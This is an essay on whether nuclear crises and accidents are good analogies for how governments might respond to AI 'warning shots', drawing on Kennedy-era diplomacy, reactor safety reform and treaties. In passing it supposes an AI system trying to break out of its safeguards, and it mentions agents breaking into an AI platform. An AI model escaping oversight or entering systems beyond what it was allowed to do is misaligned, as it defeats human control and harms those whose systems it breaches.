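# Nuclear accidents and crises as analogies for the response to AI warning shots

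## What a warning shot is, and the three nuclear events that AI writers cite

In writing about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), a warning shot is an event that does limited harm but reveals a much larger future danger. Some AI researchers and executives expect governments to leave advanced AI largely uncontrolled until such an event frightens them into acting. AI has only a short history of accidents, so people asking whether a fright would help often turn to nuclear history. They usually cite three events: the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war; the March 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania; and the April 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine.

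### Warning shots, near misses and worst cases

AISafety.info's *What is a "warning shot"?*, a page on an introductory website about AI risk, traces the term to "What failure looks like", a 2019 article by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. The page describes two usages. Some people call any AI-caused event that inspires concern a warning shot, while others reserve the term for events with disastrous consequences such as mass death. If an AI system tried to break out of its safeguards and its operators caught it before it did any harm, the event would count only under the broad usage. EA Forum's *Warning shot*, an entry on a discussion site for effective altruists, gives the strictest version of the narrow usage. It defines a warning shot as a global catastrophe that lowers existential risk (roughly, the risk of human extinction) by making people more worried about later catastrophes.

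That strict definition has two drawbacks. It excludes all three nuclear events, since none was a global catastrophe, although AISafety.info names Three Mile Island as a notable warning shot. It also requires a warning shot to succeed. An event that alarmed everybody but led only to useless measures would not qualify, so nobody could sensibly ask whether warning shots work. A definition that mentions only visible danger and limited harm leaves that question open.

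A near miss is an event in which a disaster was possible but did not happen. It can't serve as a warning until somebody notices it, which may take decades, and people who notice it may disagree about what they saw. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern made this point about Sydney, the erratic chatbot that Microsoft released in 2023, writing that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". If one observer is alarmed by an incident, another can always dismiss it as a minor, easily patched bug and point out that nothing bad happened.

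A disaster that is already about as bad as the technology can produce also differs from a warning shot, because it can't reveal a larger danger. Whether Chernobyl was such a disaster depends on what happened there.

### The Cuban Missile Crisis, October 1962

On 16 October 1962, US President John F. Kennedy saw aerial photographs of Soviet missile bases in Cuba. Soviet officials had repeatedly denied installing nuclear missiles there. According to the *Introduction to The Presidential Recordings of John F. Kennedy, Volume 4*, the missiles were 90 miles from Florida and would be able to reach most of the continental United States. Kennedy at first favoured air strikes on the sites but then chose a naval blockade. He announced it on television on 22 October and signed the order the next day.

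Both sides worked with late or wrong information. On the morning of 24 October Kennedy's advisers believed that Soviet ships were close to the blockade line, and were relieved to hear that they had stopped. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had in fact ordered ships to turn around shortly after Kennedy's broadcast, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Messages between the two leaders took 11 hours to get through, and *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* (Allison, 2022) points out that this delay itself risked catastrophe. When Khrushchev demanded that the United States remove its own missiles from Turkey, Kennedy ignored the message in public. In private, his brother Robert told the Soviet ambassador that the missiles would go, provided that this stayed out of any public settlement, according to a State Department summary reproduced in Exploros' *The Cuban Missile Crisis October 1962*.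 On 28 October Khrushchev announced that the Soviet Union would dismantle its missiles in Cuba, and the public did not know that the promise about Turkey was an important part of what had ended the confrontation.

Some of the worst dangers were also hidden at the time, and *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman, 2022) lists several. American destroyers attacked three Soviet submarines without knowing that each carried a nuclear torpedo. This became known only forty years later, along with crew members' claims that one captain had ordered the torpedo armed. American officials who wanted to invade Cuba did not know that Soviet forces there had battlefield nuclear weapons to repel an invasion. At the height of the crisis, an American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, which could have led to the use of nuclear air-to-air missiles. Khrushchev knew what weapons he had sent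 to Cuba, but neither leader could know what a submarine captain or a lost pilot was about to do.

People still disagree about how close the world came to war in the Cuban missile crisis. Kennedy put the odds between one in three and even. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put them at one in a hundred, and C. Douglas Dillon, another member of the group that advised Kennedy, said its members had seen no real risk of a nuclear exchange. Hellman puts the risk above 10%, because he thinks humanity would probably not survive ten such crises. He also warns that participants sometimes had reasons to play the risk up or down. Allison thinks nothing historians have since found suggests that Kennedy's estimate was too high. The disagreement matters for the AI analogy because even the best documented near miss has not produced an agreed figure for the danger. The crisis did work as a warning,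 since both leaders came away alarmed and soon negotiated agreements, but the submarine torpedoes played no part in American alarm.

### Three Mile Island, March 1979

The accident at Three Mile Island began at about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, in the non-nuclear part of the plant. The flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor's cooling system stopped. Pressure in the reactor rose. As designed, a relief valve opened to lower it, and the reactor shut itself off. The valve should have closed after about ten seconds, but it stuck open, and cooling water drained out through it.

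A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so it still needs water. The World Nuclear Association's *Three Mile Island Accident* explains that the instruments did not show that the valve was open, and the operators could not diagnose the problem because their training had not prepared them for such an emergency. They wrongly concluded that there was too much water and cut back the emergency supply. The water level fell, the core overheated, and part of it melted.

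For several days afterwards, officials worried that a hydrogen bubble inside the reactor vessel might explode. That fear ended on Sunday 1 April, when experts established that the vessel held no oxygen for the hydrogen to burn with, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*. By then about 140,000 people had left the area voluntarily. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a reactor accident and its cover-up, had reached cinemas twelve days before the accident.

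The accident released little radiation. The NRC estimates that the roughly 2 million people around the plant received on average about 1 millirem above their usual dose. A chest X-ray gives about 6 millirem, and natural sources in the area give 100 to 125 millirem a year, so the average extra dose equaled three or four days of background radiation. Memorial University's *Radiation Exposure & Dosimetry at Three Mile Island Accident* quotes the NRC as saying that even a person standing at the edge of the site would have received less than 100 millirem. Other federal departments, the state of Pennsylvania and several independent groups also studied the consequences, which matters because the NRC had its own reputation to protect. Nobody died in the accident. Of the three events, Three Mile Island is the clearest example of a warning shot, because it showed that a commercial reactor core could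 melt and did very little harm.

### Chernobyl, April 1986

The Chernobyl accident happened during a safety test. Engineers wanted to know whether, in a power cut, the plant's turbine would generate enough electricity as it slowed down to keep the cooling pumps running until the diesel generators took over. In the early hours of 26 April 1986, the operators of reactor 4 ran the test at very low power, with several protections switched off. Two features of the reactor's design made this dangerous. In this type of reactor, unlike in most, the nuclear reaction sped up when cooling water boiled away. The control rods, which operators insert to stop the reaction, also had graphite tips that briefly increased it as they went in. When the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button, power surged, steam blew the reactor apart, and the exposed core caught fire.

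The Soviet authorities said nothing at first. On 28 April, workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden detected abnormally high radiation. The Soviet authorities admitted the accident only under Swedish pressure, and then played down its severity. They gave a full account on 25 August, at a meeting with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-affiliated body for nuclear cooperation. Fallout had meanwhile reached Scandinavia and Germany. The authorities evacuated about 116,000 people at first and resettled some 210,000 more in later years.

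About 30 people died within three months of the Chernobyl accident, according to AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a survey of events that changed policy on various technologies. The later toll is disputed. AI Impacts cites a World Health Organization estimate of about 9,000 excess cancer deaths. The Chernobyl Forum, a group of UN agencies and governments, estimated in 2005 that there would be up to 4,000 among the most heavily exposed people, while Greenpeace estimated about 93,000 the following year. Much of the gap arises because the studies cover different populations. All the estimates multiply a small risk by a large number of people, and nobody can distinguish the resulting deaths from the far greater number of cancers that would have occurred anyway.

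Chernobyl was close to the worst case for a reactor accident. It could still reveal other dangers, since more than a dozen reactors of the same design were running and no treaty obliged a state to warn its neighbours of a release. But these pointed to more harm of the same kind, hardly to something much larger, so on a strict reading Chernobyl does not meet the definition of a warning shot. People who speak of an "AI Chernobyl" are comparing it with human extinction, and nearly any disaster is limited by that standard. Chernobyl is therefore evidence of how governments behave after a catastrophe, and much weaker evidence of how they would behave after a hint of one.

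### The argument that the cases support

According to NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that the chief executive of a leading AI company had privately called a Chernobyl-scale disaster the best case, because it would get governments to regulate. Gardels's *AI Has Already Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, published in July 2026, the month OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, quotes a podcast interview in which Russell explained the reasoning more fully. The executive does not expect governments to step in before such a disaster, and he fears that without one they never will and a much bigger, perhaps irreversible catastrophe will follow. The remark is second-hand, and Russell did not name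 the executive. It is evidence only of what someone running an AI company believes about governments.

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, made a similar forecast to the *Guardian* in November 2026. "Either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl", he said, adding that this might be enough to make people pay attention. Hinton had in mind an AI-powered attack on energy systems that caused a huge and lasting power failure, but one from which society could recover (Landymore, 2026, *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout" Caused by AI*).

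Hinton thinks a disaster may be enough to get attention, while the executive makes the stronger claim that governments won't act without one. That claim is doubtful as a general rule, since states agreed to the Antarctic Treaty in 1959 and the Outer Space Treaty in 1967 without a major disaster in either place. It may still be true of AI, where companies and countries are competing much harder.

Behind both claims lies an argument with four premises:

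1. A serious scare gets the attention of the public and of governments.
2. That attention produces action.
3. The action reduces the real danger.
4. AI would follow the same course.

The argument also assumes that a scare will come, and in time. *Preparing for a Warning Shot*, a post on the EA Forum, says that early writers on AI safety often expected AI to go from seeming fine to being out of control with little in between. The post considers that assumption weaker now, given how unevenly AI abilities have developed. Three Mile Island shows that an accident can get a great deal of attention while doing almost no measurable harm, but it is less certain that this would still happen. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* argues that people could now reframe or dismiss an event that might once have united a country, or that other information could crowd it out.

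### Why attention often fails to produce action

The standard account of the gap between attention and action comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon. In his model, three things develop largely independently: the problems that worry officials, the proposals that specialists have worked out, and the politics of the moment, meaning the public mood, the people in office and pressure from interest groups. Major change becomes possible in short periods, which Kingdon called policy windows, when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and a favourable political mood coincide. Somebody also has to use the window, typically an advocate who has been promoting a proposal for years and now has a problem to attach it to. A disaster supplies the problem and may also shift the mood, but somebody still has to write the proposal, and the window may close before it is ready.

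The size of a disaster does not settle what governments do about it. Chemists warned in 1974 that certain industrial gases could destroy the ozone layer, and industry lobbied successfully against regulation for ten years. When scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, a UN agency had already done preparatory work for a treaty, the chemical company DuPont had profitable substitutes, and the Reagan administration came to support a strong agreement. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, puts the toll of Covid-19 at 15 to 35 million extra deaths. That is more than a hundred times even Greenpeace's figure for Chernobyl. The essay observes that societies have since done surprisingly little to prepare for another pandemic, though stockpiles, wastewater monitoring and cleaner indoor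 air are all available.

The same essay applies this kind of reasoning to AI and lists the conditions a warning shot would have to meet to work. It would have to come early enough, make a strong and sudden impression, and surprise people. People would also have to blame AI for it. This is the problem of attribution, which means convincing those who must act of what caused the event. A workable policy would have to be at hand. The essay also requires a backlash against AI development itself, because it starts from the view that building superintelligence with anything like today's understanding would kill everyone and that governments should therefore halt frontier development. A reader who wants better safeguards but no halt could drop the backlash condition. The other conditions would still apply, and the essay considers it quite plausible that no event will meet them all.

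Kingdon's model explains past laws better than it predicts new ones, because a favourable mood is much easier to identify once a law has passed. It also doesn't guarantee that the law will be good. As *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* notes, the policies adopted in these windows are often the ones that are ready and look easy, and such policies may not address the danger that opened the window.

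## Responses held up as successes: the hotline, the test ban, reactor safety reform and the Chernobyl treaties

### The hotline

The hotline between Washington and Moscow suited its purpose best of the measures that followed the three events. It was meant to fix the slow exchange of messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev. *In Case of Emergency* (Maranzani, 2013) attributes some of the delay to translation. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) describes how Kennedy's advisers received contradictory letters from Khrushchev and based decisions on guesses about what Moscow intended.

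The United States proposed a direct link on 12 December 1962. The Soviet Union accepted on 5 April 1963, the two governments signed an agreement on 20 June, and the line opened on 30 August. People usually picture a red telephone, but the link was a teletype. Under the agreement, reproduced in FAS's *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), Moscow wrote in Russian and Washington in English, so each side translated what it received. Each government supplied the other with teletype machines, and a radio circuit backed up the cable.

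The idea of a hotline predated the Cuban missile crisis. Miller notes that somebody had raised it, without success, as early as 1958. FAS's *Hot Line Agreements* records that both governments included faster communication between leaders in their draft disarmament treaties in the spring and summer of 1962. But these were plans for general and complete disarmament, and the Soviet Union would not separate its smaller proposals from the rest. After the crisis, the United States proposed the link as a separate measure, and the Soviet Union accepted. In Kingdon's terms, the proposal was ready, and the crisis supplied the problem and the political mood.

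The line's record is mixed. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967 the two governments exchanged twenty messages over it, and the United States used it to explain its fleet movements in the Mediterranean. Then the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, sent a message threatening military action unless the war stopped within hours, and President Lyndon Johnson ordered the US Sixth Fleet closer to Syria. Miller concludes that the hotline intensified the crisis at that moment. The hotline also didn't address some of the worst dangers of 1962, since no message between leaders could have reached a submarine captain in time. A Harvard group warned in 1983 that it might not survive anything beyond a very limited nuclear exchange. Still, it was an effective response to one narrow part of the danger. It cost little, the two governments have kept it running and modernised it ever since, and other rivals,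 including India and Pakistan, have set up their own.

### The test ban

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 5 August 1963. It prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Underground explosions remained legal as long as no radioactive debris crossed a border.

The missile crisis is less clearly a cause of the test ban treaty than of the hotline. The U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere*, an official history with the treaty text, traces the ban to public alarm over fallout and doesn't mention the Cuban crisis. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb at Bikini atoll in the Pacific exploded with almost double the expected force. Fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat and the people of a nearby atoll. Test-ban talks began in May 1955 but stalled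 over inspections, because an underground test can look like an earthquake on a seismograph. By the early 1960s the Soviet Union would allow at most three inspections a year on its territory, while the United States wanted at least seven.

A partial ban avoided that quarrel because both sides agreed that they could already detect tests in the other environments. The United States and Britain had proposed one in 1962, and the Soviet Union had rejected it, but Khrushchev endorsed the idea on 2 July 1963. Formal talks opened on 15 July and finished within ten days.

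That reversal is the best evidence that the crisis mattered. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2010) attributes the 1963 treaty to protests over fallout and a wish to reduce confrontation after the crisis. Khrushchev had other reasons too, including an increasingly open quarrel with China. The fallout scare probably explains why a treaty was under discussion and why it took the form it did, and the crisis helps explain why the two sides signed it when they did.

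The 1963 treaty did much more to reduce fallout than to slow the arms race. After it, the United States carried out roughly 700 more nuclear tests and the Soviet Union nearly 500, all underground and more than each had carried out before. The American stockpile peaked at about 31,000 warheads in 1967. The Soviet stockpile grew, by outside estimates, from about 4,000 warheads in 1963 to about 40,000 in 1986. A treaty limiting the size of underground tests was not signed until 1974, and its limit of 150 kilotons was about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. France and China did not sign the 1963 treaty and tested in the atmosphere for years afterward.

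Defenders of the treaty reply that it prepared the way for later agreements. The Option Space, a newsletter that has studied whether AI warning shots would lead to international agreements, describes the hotline and the test ban as groundwork for the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the first strategic arms agreement of 1972. Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, a former US intelligence official, told NTI, a nuclear security organisation, that the near miss shook both governments and that they quickly made such agreements. The treaty texts give the defenders some support. In 1963 the three governments declared that they sought an end to all test explosions, and the preamble to the Non-Proliferation Treaty repeats that aim. Allison credits the wider effort with keeping the number of nuclear-armed states to nine, when Kennedy had feared 15 to 25.

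The reply is stronger on the spread of nuclear weapons than on the arms race, which continued for two decades. The sequence of agreements also does not by itself show that the first made the later ones possible, because the same fear of war could have produced them all.

### Reactor safety after Three Mile Island

Two weeks after the Three Mile Island accident, President Jimmy Carter set up a commission of inquiry under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. *Lessons Learned from "Lessons Learned"* (Blandford and May, 2012) summarises its findings, which were largely about organisations. The kind of valve that stuck open had failed eleven times before, but the industry had not shared this information. Many utility executives treated a nuclear plant like any other power station, attending to its output and leaving the daily running to others. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had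 issued so many rules that operators could believe a plant was safe because it complied with them. Control rooms made emergencies harder to manage because their designers had paid too little attention to how people would read and use the instruments.

The commission wanted to restructure the NRC completely and abolish its five-member leadership. The leadership structure survived, but the agency changed a good deal in other ways. By its own account, it tightened requirements for operator training, staffing and control-room instruments. It ordered plants to rehearse emergencies several times a year and to report significant events immediately to a centre it staffed around the clock. It also expanded its resident inspector programme so that at least two inspectors worked full-time at each plant.

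Plants did not always make the safety improvements that new requirements called for. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by the watchdog group POGO, counted 76 high-priority improvements still outstanding across at least 62 plants. The NRC had listed some of the underlying problems as "resolved" as early as 1978. One of them, a weakness in an emergency cooling system that could lead to a meltdown, had come back four times since the NRC declared it resolved.

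The utilities responded by creating INPO, which they began organising within weeks of the accident and formally established in December 1979. The NRC had until then mostly left the management of plants to their owners, and INPO began to oversee it. Its first chief executive, Eugene Wilkinson, was a retired admiral from the US nuclear navy, whose safety record the industry wanted to match. INPO's inspectors deal with workers, managers and senior executives at each plant, and INPO then rates the plant and keeps the rating private. According to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*, INPO shows the utilities' chief executives a ranking of plants from best to worst in a closed session every year. Insurers also use the ratings to set premiums, so a poor rating can cost a utility money.

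Competent companies accepted this intrusion because they feared one another's mistakes. The standard explanation, given in Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, a 1994 study of the industry's transformation, is that utilities believed a disaster at any one plant would seriously damage them all, because the public and Congress were unlikely to distinguish a careful utility from a careless one. Each company therefore had a reason to help INPO fix the worst-run plant in the country.

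American plants did become safer and more reliable. According to the World Nuclear Association, significant events, as the NRC counts them, fell from 2.38 per reactor in 1985 to 0.10 in 1997. The median plant could deliver 62.7% of its maximum output in 1980 and almost 90% in 2000. It is harder to say how much INPO contributed. The event figures start six years after the accident, so they don't show the rate before it, and the NRC's reforms and longer experience also helped. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) describes 1998 research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that modelled INPO's effect and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output.

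Those benefits also made it easier to persuade companies to invest in safety. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. Blandford and May found that companies more often adopted lessons that made operations more efficient than lessons, such as improving flood defences, that required spending now to avoid an uncertain disaster. INPO's record is therefore weaker evidence about precautions that bring a company no profit.

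### Could AI companies copy INPO?

In an October 2026 opinion article for Live Science, *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Akhil Bhardwaj proposed the nuclear industry's self-regulation as a blueprint for AI companies. He thinks government regulation is essential but asks whether the companies can act before they lose credibility and face legal consequences. He thinks the largest ones increasingly understand that they are hostages of one another, and he warns that an incident could soon shut down an electricity grid or a city's water supply.

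Competition between AI companies is a difficulty for the proposal. The utilities Rees describes feared that they would all suffer for one company's accident, so each had a reason to restrain the worst performer. Bhardwaj himself says that when one AI company pushes ahead recklessly, others may feel compelled to follow, which gives each a reason to relax its own precautions. INPO faced little of this pressure because American utilities in 1979 were mostly regional monopolies that rarely competed for customers. An engineer could tell another utility how a valve had failed without losing business to it. AI companies compete for the same customers, staff and investors, and a frank account of a failure may reveal how a system works or help a plaintiff.

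INPO also had a regulator behind it, the NRC, that could close plants. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years without getting it to change. Its criticism helped to force out the utility's top executives only after the plant was closed and losing money. The commitment that AI executives signed at the White House in September 2026 provides for no public authority to receive reports or impose sanctions, as Görgen (2026) points out in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*. Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the commitment will need binding enforcement or federal oversight.

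New reactor companies will test whether INPO's model works beyond the established utilities. Every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, but membership is voluntary, and Camacho reports that several of the new companies, many of them founded by technology entrepreneurs, are reluctant to join. Of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors, only one had joined INPO's programme for suppliers by April 2026. Some of the others said it was too early to commit, and INPO expects more to join as they get closer to generating electricity. These firms have no plants to lose yet and have not seen the gains in reliability. AI companies are more like these firms than like the utilities of 1979. Meanwhile, the NRC's chair has cited the industry's strong safety culture as a reason to reduce the agency's inspections, which would weaken the authority that helped INPO to work.

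Incident reporting may be easier to borrow, because the law can require it. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a scheme that draws on the NRC's system, among others. Companies would have to explain why an advanced AI system poses no threat to national security before releasing it. They would then have 24 hours to report any event that weakened that argument, even if the event did no harm. A government agency could investigate and order changes at every relevant company. This rule would address the problem of the eleven earlier valve failures without relying on competitors to warn one another.

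### The Chernobyl treaties, the reactor repairs and WANO

On 26 September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl explosion, the IAEA's member states adopted two conventions. The Convention on Early Notification requires a state to warn others at once of a nuclear accident whose fallout may cross a border and endanger them, and to give them the details they need to protect themselves. The Convention on Assistance sets out how a state can ask for help after an accident and how others can provide it.

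Chernobyl clearly caused both conventions, since the first addressed the Soviet failure to notify other countries. They were agreed quickly largely because the IAEA had already published non-binding guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985. The Option Space argues that without the agency the same agreements would probably have taken years. The Soviet Union was already a member, so nobody had to persuade it to attend a conference called by its Cold War opponents, and the agency's staff knew both how reactors worked and how to draft a treaty.

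The conventions cover what governments do after an accident. Had they been in force in April 1986, Moscow should have told Sweden about the release before Swedish workers detected it, but the reactor would still have exploded. States did not adopt a binding convention on the safety of the plants themselves until 1994. It relies on governments reviewing one another's reports and has no penalties.

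Soviet engineers did more to prevent a second Chernobyl. They altered the control rods in the remaining reactors of the same design, made emergency shutdown faster and added neutron-absorbing material so that the reaction no longer sped up so dangerously when water boiled away. They could have started earlier. Blandford and May note that tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania revealed the control-rod problem in 1983, but the responsible organisations essentially ignored it. The repaired reactors still lacked the strong containment buildings usual in the West, and the last one at Chernobyl ran until 2000.

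In 1989 the world's nuclear operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), modelled on INPO. Like INPO, it sends teams of peers to inspect plants and collects performance data. Blandford and May judge it much weaker than INPO because it has no real authority and cannot offer financial rewards, and they say it mainly shares information. If INPO's methods became much less effective when nuclear operators themselves applied them internationally, an AI version covering American and Chinese companies would face at least the same problem.

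### Five conditions for an international agreement

The Option Space compared nuclear accidents, ozone depletion and pandemics to find out when a warning shot leads to an international agreement. It found agreement more likely when five conditions were already in place: a capable institution, a clear cause, harm that crossed borders, governments with aligned interests, and a solution ready to use. Its study discusses Three Mile Island and Chernobyl at length and mentions the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, where an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power, and three reactor cores melted. The table applies the conditions to all three accidents.

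| Condition | Three Mile Island, 1979 | Chernobyl, 1986 | Fukushima, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable institution | Yes, the IAEA | Yes, the IAEA | Yes, the IAEA |
| Clear attribution | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harm across borders | No | Yes, in much of Europe | Slight; the worst contamination was in and near Japan |
| Political alignment | No; governments saw an American problem | Yes; foreign pressure met a new Soviet policy of openness | Partial; governments disagreed about new obligations |
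| Ready solution | Yes, for US plants | Yes, for warning and assistance | Yes, for plants; none agreed for a treaty |
| International result | Voluntary IAEA safety reviews | Two binding conventions | A non-binding action plan |

The IAEA existed and the cause was clear in all three cases, so neither condition can explain why only Chernobyl quickly produced binding treaties. Harm across borders and political alignment fit the pattern better, but alignment is hard to judge separately from the result. After Fukushima, for example, Switzerland proposed a binding amendment to the 1994 safety convention, but governments settled for a non-binding declaration in 2015. The main evidence that their interests were not aligned is that they did not agree on the amendment.

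Three accidents are too few to separate the effects of five conditions, and The Option Space calls its list a rough map, not a predictive model. The list also concerns whether governments reach an agreement, not whether the danger falls. Three Mile Island produced no treaty, but the training and inspections that followed it do more to prevent a meltdown than either of the 1986 conventions.

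## Overreaction, misdirected response and ignored warnings

People also cite Three Mile Island and Chernobyl as examples of failed responses, but they have different failures in mind. An overreaction does more harm than it prevents. A misdirected response deals with the visible harm, or with a convenient target, and leaves the main danger in place. In other cases, nobody acts on a warning. It helps to know which failure happened, because a government worried about overreaction will try to do less after an accident, while one worried about ignored warnings will try to do more beforehand.

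### The claim that fear crippled nuclear power

*The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), argues that public backlash after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl derailed the nuclear industry. It cites statistical analysis that links Three Mile Island to a 72% fall in reactor construction worldwide, and adds that countries were over 90% less likely to build nuclear plants after Chernobyl than before. CNAS fears that overreaction to one large AI disaster could stall AI in the same way, so it wants the government to keep its capacity to prevent such a disaster while avoiding heavy rules based on speculation.

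This history counts as an overreaction only if the accidents frightened people, the fear stopped reactors that utilities would otherwise have built, and the benefits of those reactors would have outweighed their risks.

Three Mile Island turned many Americans against new nuclear plants, but some of the support soon returned. Before the accident, about 60% supported building more plants and about 30% opposed it. Immediately afterwards, each side had about 45%. Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island*, a review of more than forty polls, reports that supporters' lead in the Harris poll fell from 26 points to 1 after the accident and recovered to 19 by August. It fell again when the Kemeny Commission reported in October, and stood at 12 in January 1980.

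The same review found that opinions about safety hardly moved. The share of people who called nuclear plants "not so safe" was only two points higher in the week after the accident than in October 1978. Opposition had begun to grow before the accident, and 56% of respondents in that October poll already opposed a plant in their own community. The wording of a question could shift opposition to new plants by 40 points, so no single poll figure deserves much weight.

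According to *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power* (Rosa, 2001), the public became ambivalent about nuclear power after Three Mile Island and firmly opposed to it after Chernobyl. In March 1999, 60% of Americans opposed new plants and 26% favoured them. CNAS dates the change earlier, reporting that nearly two-thirds opposed expansion by 1984. If that is right, most people were already opposed before Chernobyl, and the accident hardened their opposition.

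The size of an accident did not reliably predict the reaction to it. Earlier American reactor accidents, some of them fatal, attracted far less attention than Three Mile Island, which killed nobody. Three Mile Island happened just after the release of *The China Syndrome* and in a week with little other news, and it took up about 40% of the television networks' evening coverage. The plant's owner also made reassuring statements that it later had to withdraw.

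Other countries followed the same news but reacted differently. Resources' *The Accident Heard Around the World* reports that 97% of French people had heard of the accident and only 13% thought France was immune from a similar one, yet France went on building reactors. After Chernobyl, too, differences in public reaction across Europe did not match the amount of fallout each country received. Within Sweden, however, Mehic (2020) found in *The Electoral Consequences of Nuclear Fallout* that voters in areas with more fallout were more likely to vote for the anti-nuclear Greens, even after allowing for earlier views on nuclear power.

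### Whether the accidents stopped reactor building

American utilities had stopped ordering reactors before the Three Mile Island accident. Koomey and Nate Hultman point out in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* that the last order came in 1978 and that utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. About 40% of all the cancellations came before 1979 (see also Hultman and Koomey, 2013).

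The essay gives several reasons for the decline. Electricity use had grown by about 7% a year until the early 1970s, but growth slowed to about 3% after the oil shocks. Utilities aim to have 15 to 20% more capacity than peak demand requires, but from 1975 to 1984 they had at least 30% more. Interest rates reached about 20% around 1980, which was ruinous for projects that took a decade and required heavy borrowing. Some builders had begun work with as little as a tenth of the design finished. Costs also rose in France, Germany and Britain, without a comparable accident.

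Koomey and Hultman still assign the accident some of the blame. New safety rules delayed plants under construction and made them more expensive, and regulators may sometimes have gone too far. Cost and fear are also hard to separate, because opponents can make a reactor more expensive. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) found that nuclear plants cost more to build in American states with stronger environmental politics, while coal plants did not. But mass opposition to nuclear power began well before 1979, so the accident cannot explain all of this added cost.

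The best evidence on the other side is a preliminary study of 34 countries, *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024), which compared growth in the number of working reactors before and after Chernobyl in 1986. Growth fell by 0.3 to 0.7 reactors a year in the average country, depending on what else the study controlled for, and by 0.7 to 1.2 in democracies. The number of working reactors in the United States kept rising for several years after Three Mile Island and levelled off after Chernobyl.

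That timing is weak evidence of Chernobyl's effect. Reactors open many years after utilities order them, and every American reactor that opened in the 1980s had been ordered by the end of 1973. Once these were finished, the American total would have levelled off even without the Chernobyl accident. The study has no comparison group of countries unaffected by Chernobyl, so it cannot easily separate the effect of fear from that of a lack of new orders. The 72% figure that CNAS cites has a similar weakness, because American construction would have fallen after 1979 even without an accident. Fear probably made the decline deeper and longer, especially in Europe after 1986, but it did not start the decline in the United States.

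### Counting the deaths

Even if fear did stop some reactors, whether that was an overreaction depends largely on what utilities burned instead. A rough calculation shows the scale of the effect.

At Three Mile Island about 2 million people received an average of 1 millirem each, or 2,000 person-rem in total. Regulators usually assume that the risk of cancer rises in proportion to the dose, with about 5 fatal cancers for every 10,000 person-rem. On that assumption the accident would eventually cause one death.

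A 1-gigawatt reactor that runs 80% of the time produces about 7 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. Typical estimates for European power stations are that air pollution from coal kills about 25 people per terawatt-hour, and from gas about 3. At those rates, replacing the reactor with coal would kill about 175 people a year, and replacing it with gas about 21. A single year of replacing one reactor with coal would therefore do far more harm than Three Mile Island did.

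Fossil fuel would have to replace many more such reactors for 40 years before deaths from the pollution equalled those attributed to the Chernobyl accident, and the table shows how many.

| Estimated deaths from Chernobyl | Reactors replaced by coal | Reactors replaced by gas |
|---|---|---|
| 9,000 (World Health Organization) | About 1.3 | About 11 |
| 93,000 (Greenpeace) | About 13 | About 111 |

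Strictly, the deaths from pollution should be compared with those from accidents the missing reactors would have had, not with those from an accident that had already happened. The table in effect shows how many extra reactors would have justified the risk of one more Chernobyl. If the alternative was coal, very few would have been enough, even on Greenpeace's estimate. If it was gas, the number depends on which estimate is used. The calculation also assumes that the electricity was needed, which was often untrue in the United States around 1980. It counts only deaths, so it leaves out the roughly 326,000 people who had to leave their homes after Chernobyl.

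Published estimates of the harm are far larger and rest on bolder assumptions. Poberejsky and Gex (2024) blame Three Mile Island for halting the growth of American nuclear power, and estimate that nuclear power could have prevented 2.3 million premature deaths by displacing fossil fuels. Their estimate starts from an official goal of 1,000 American plants by 2000, but utilities were cancelling orders well before the accident.

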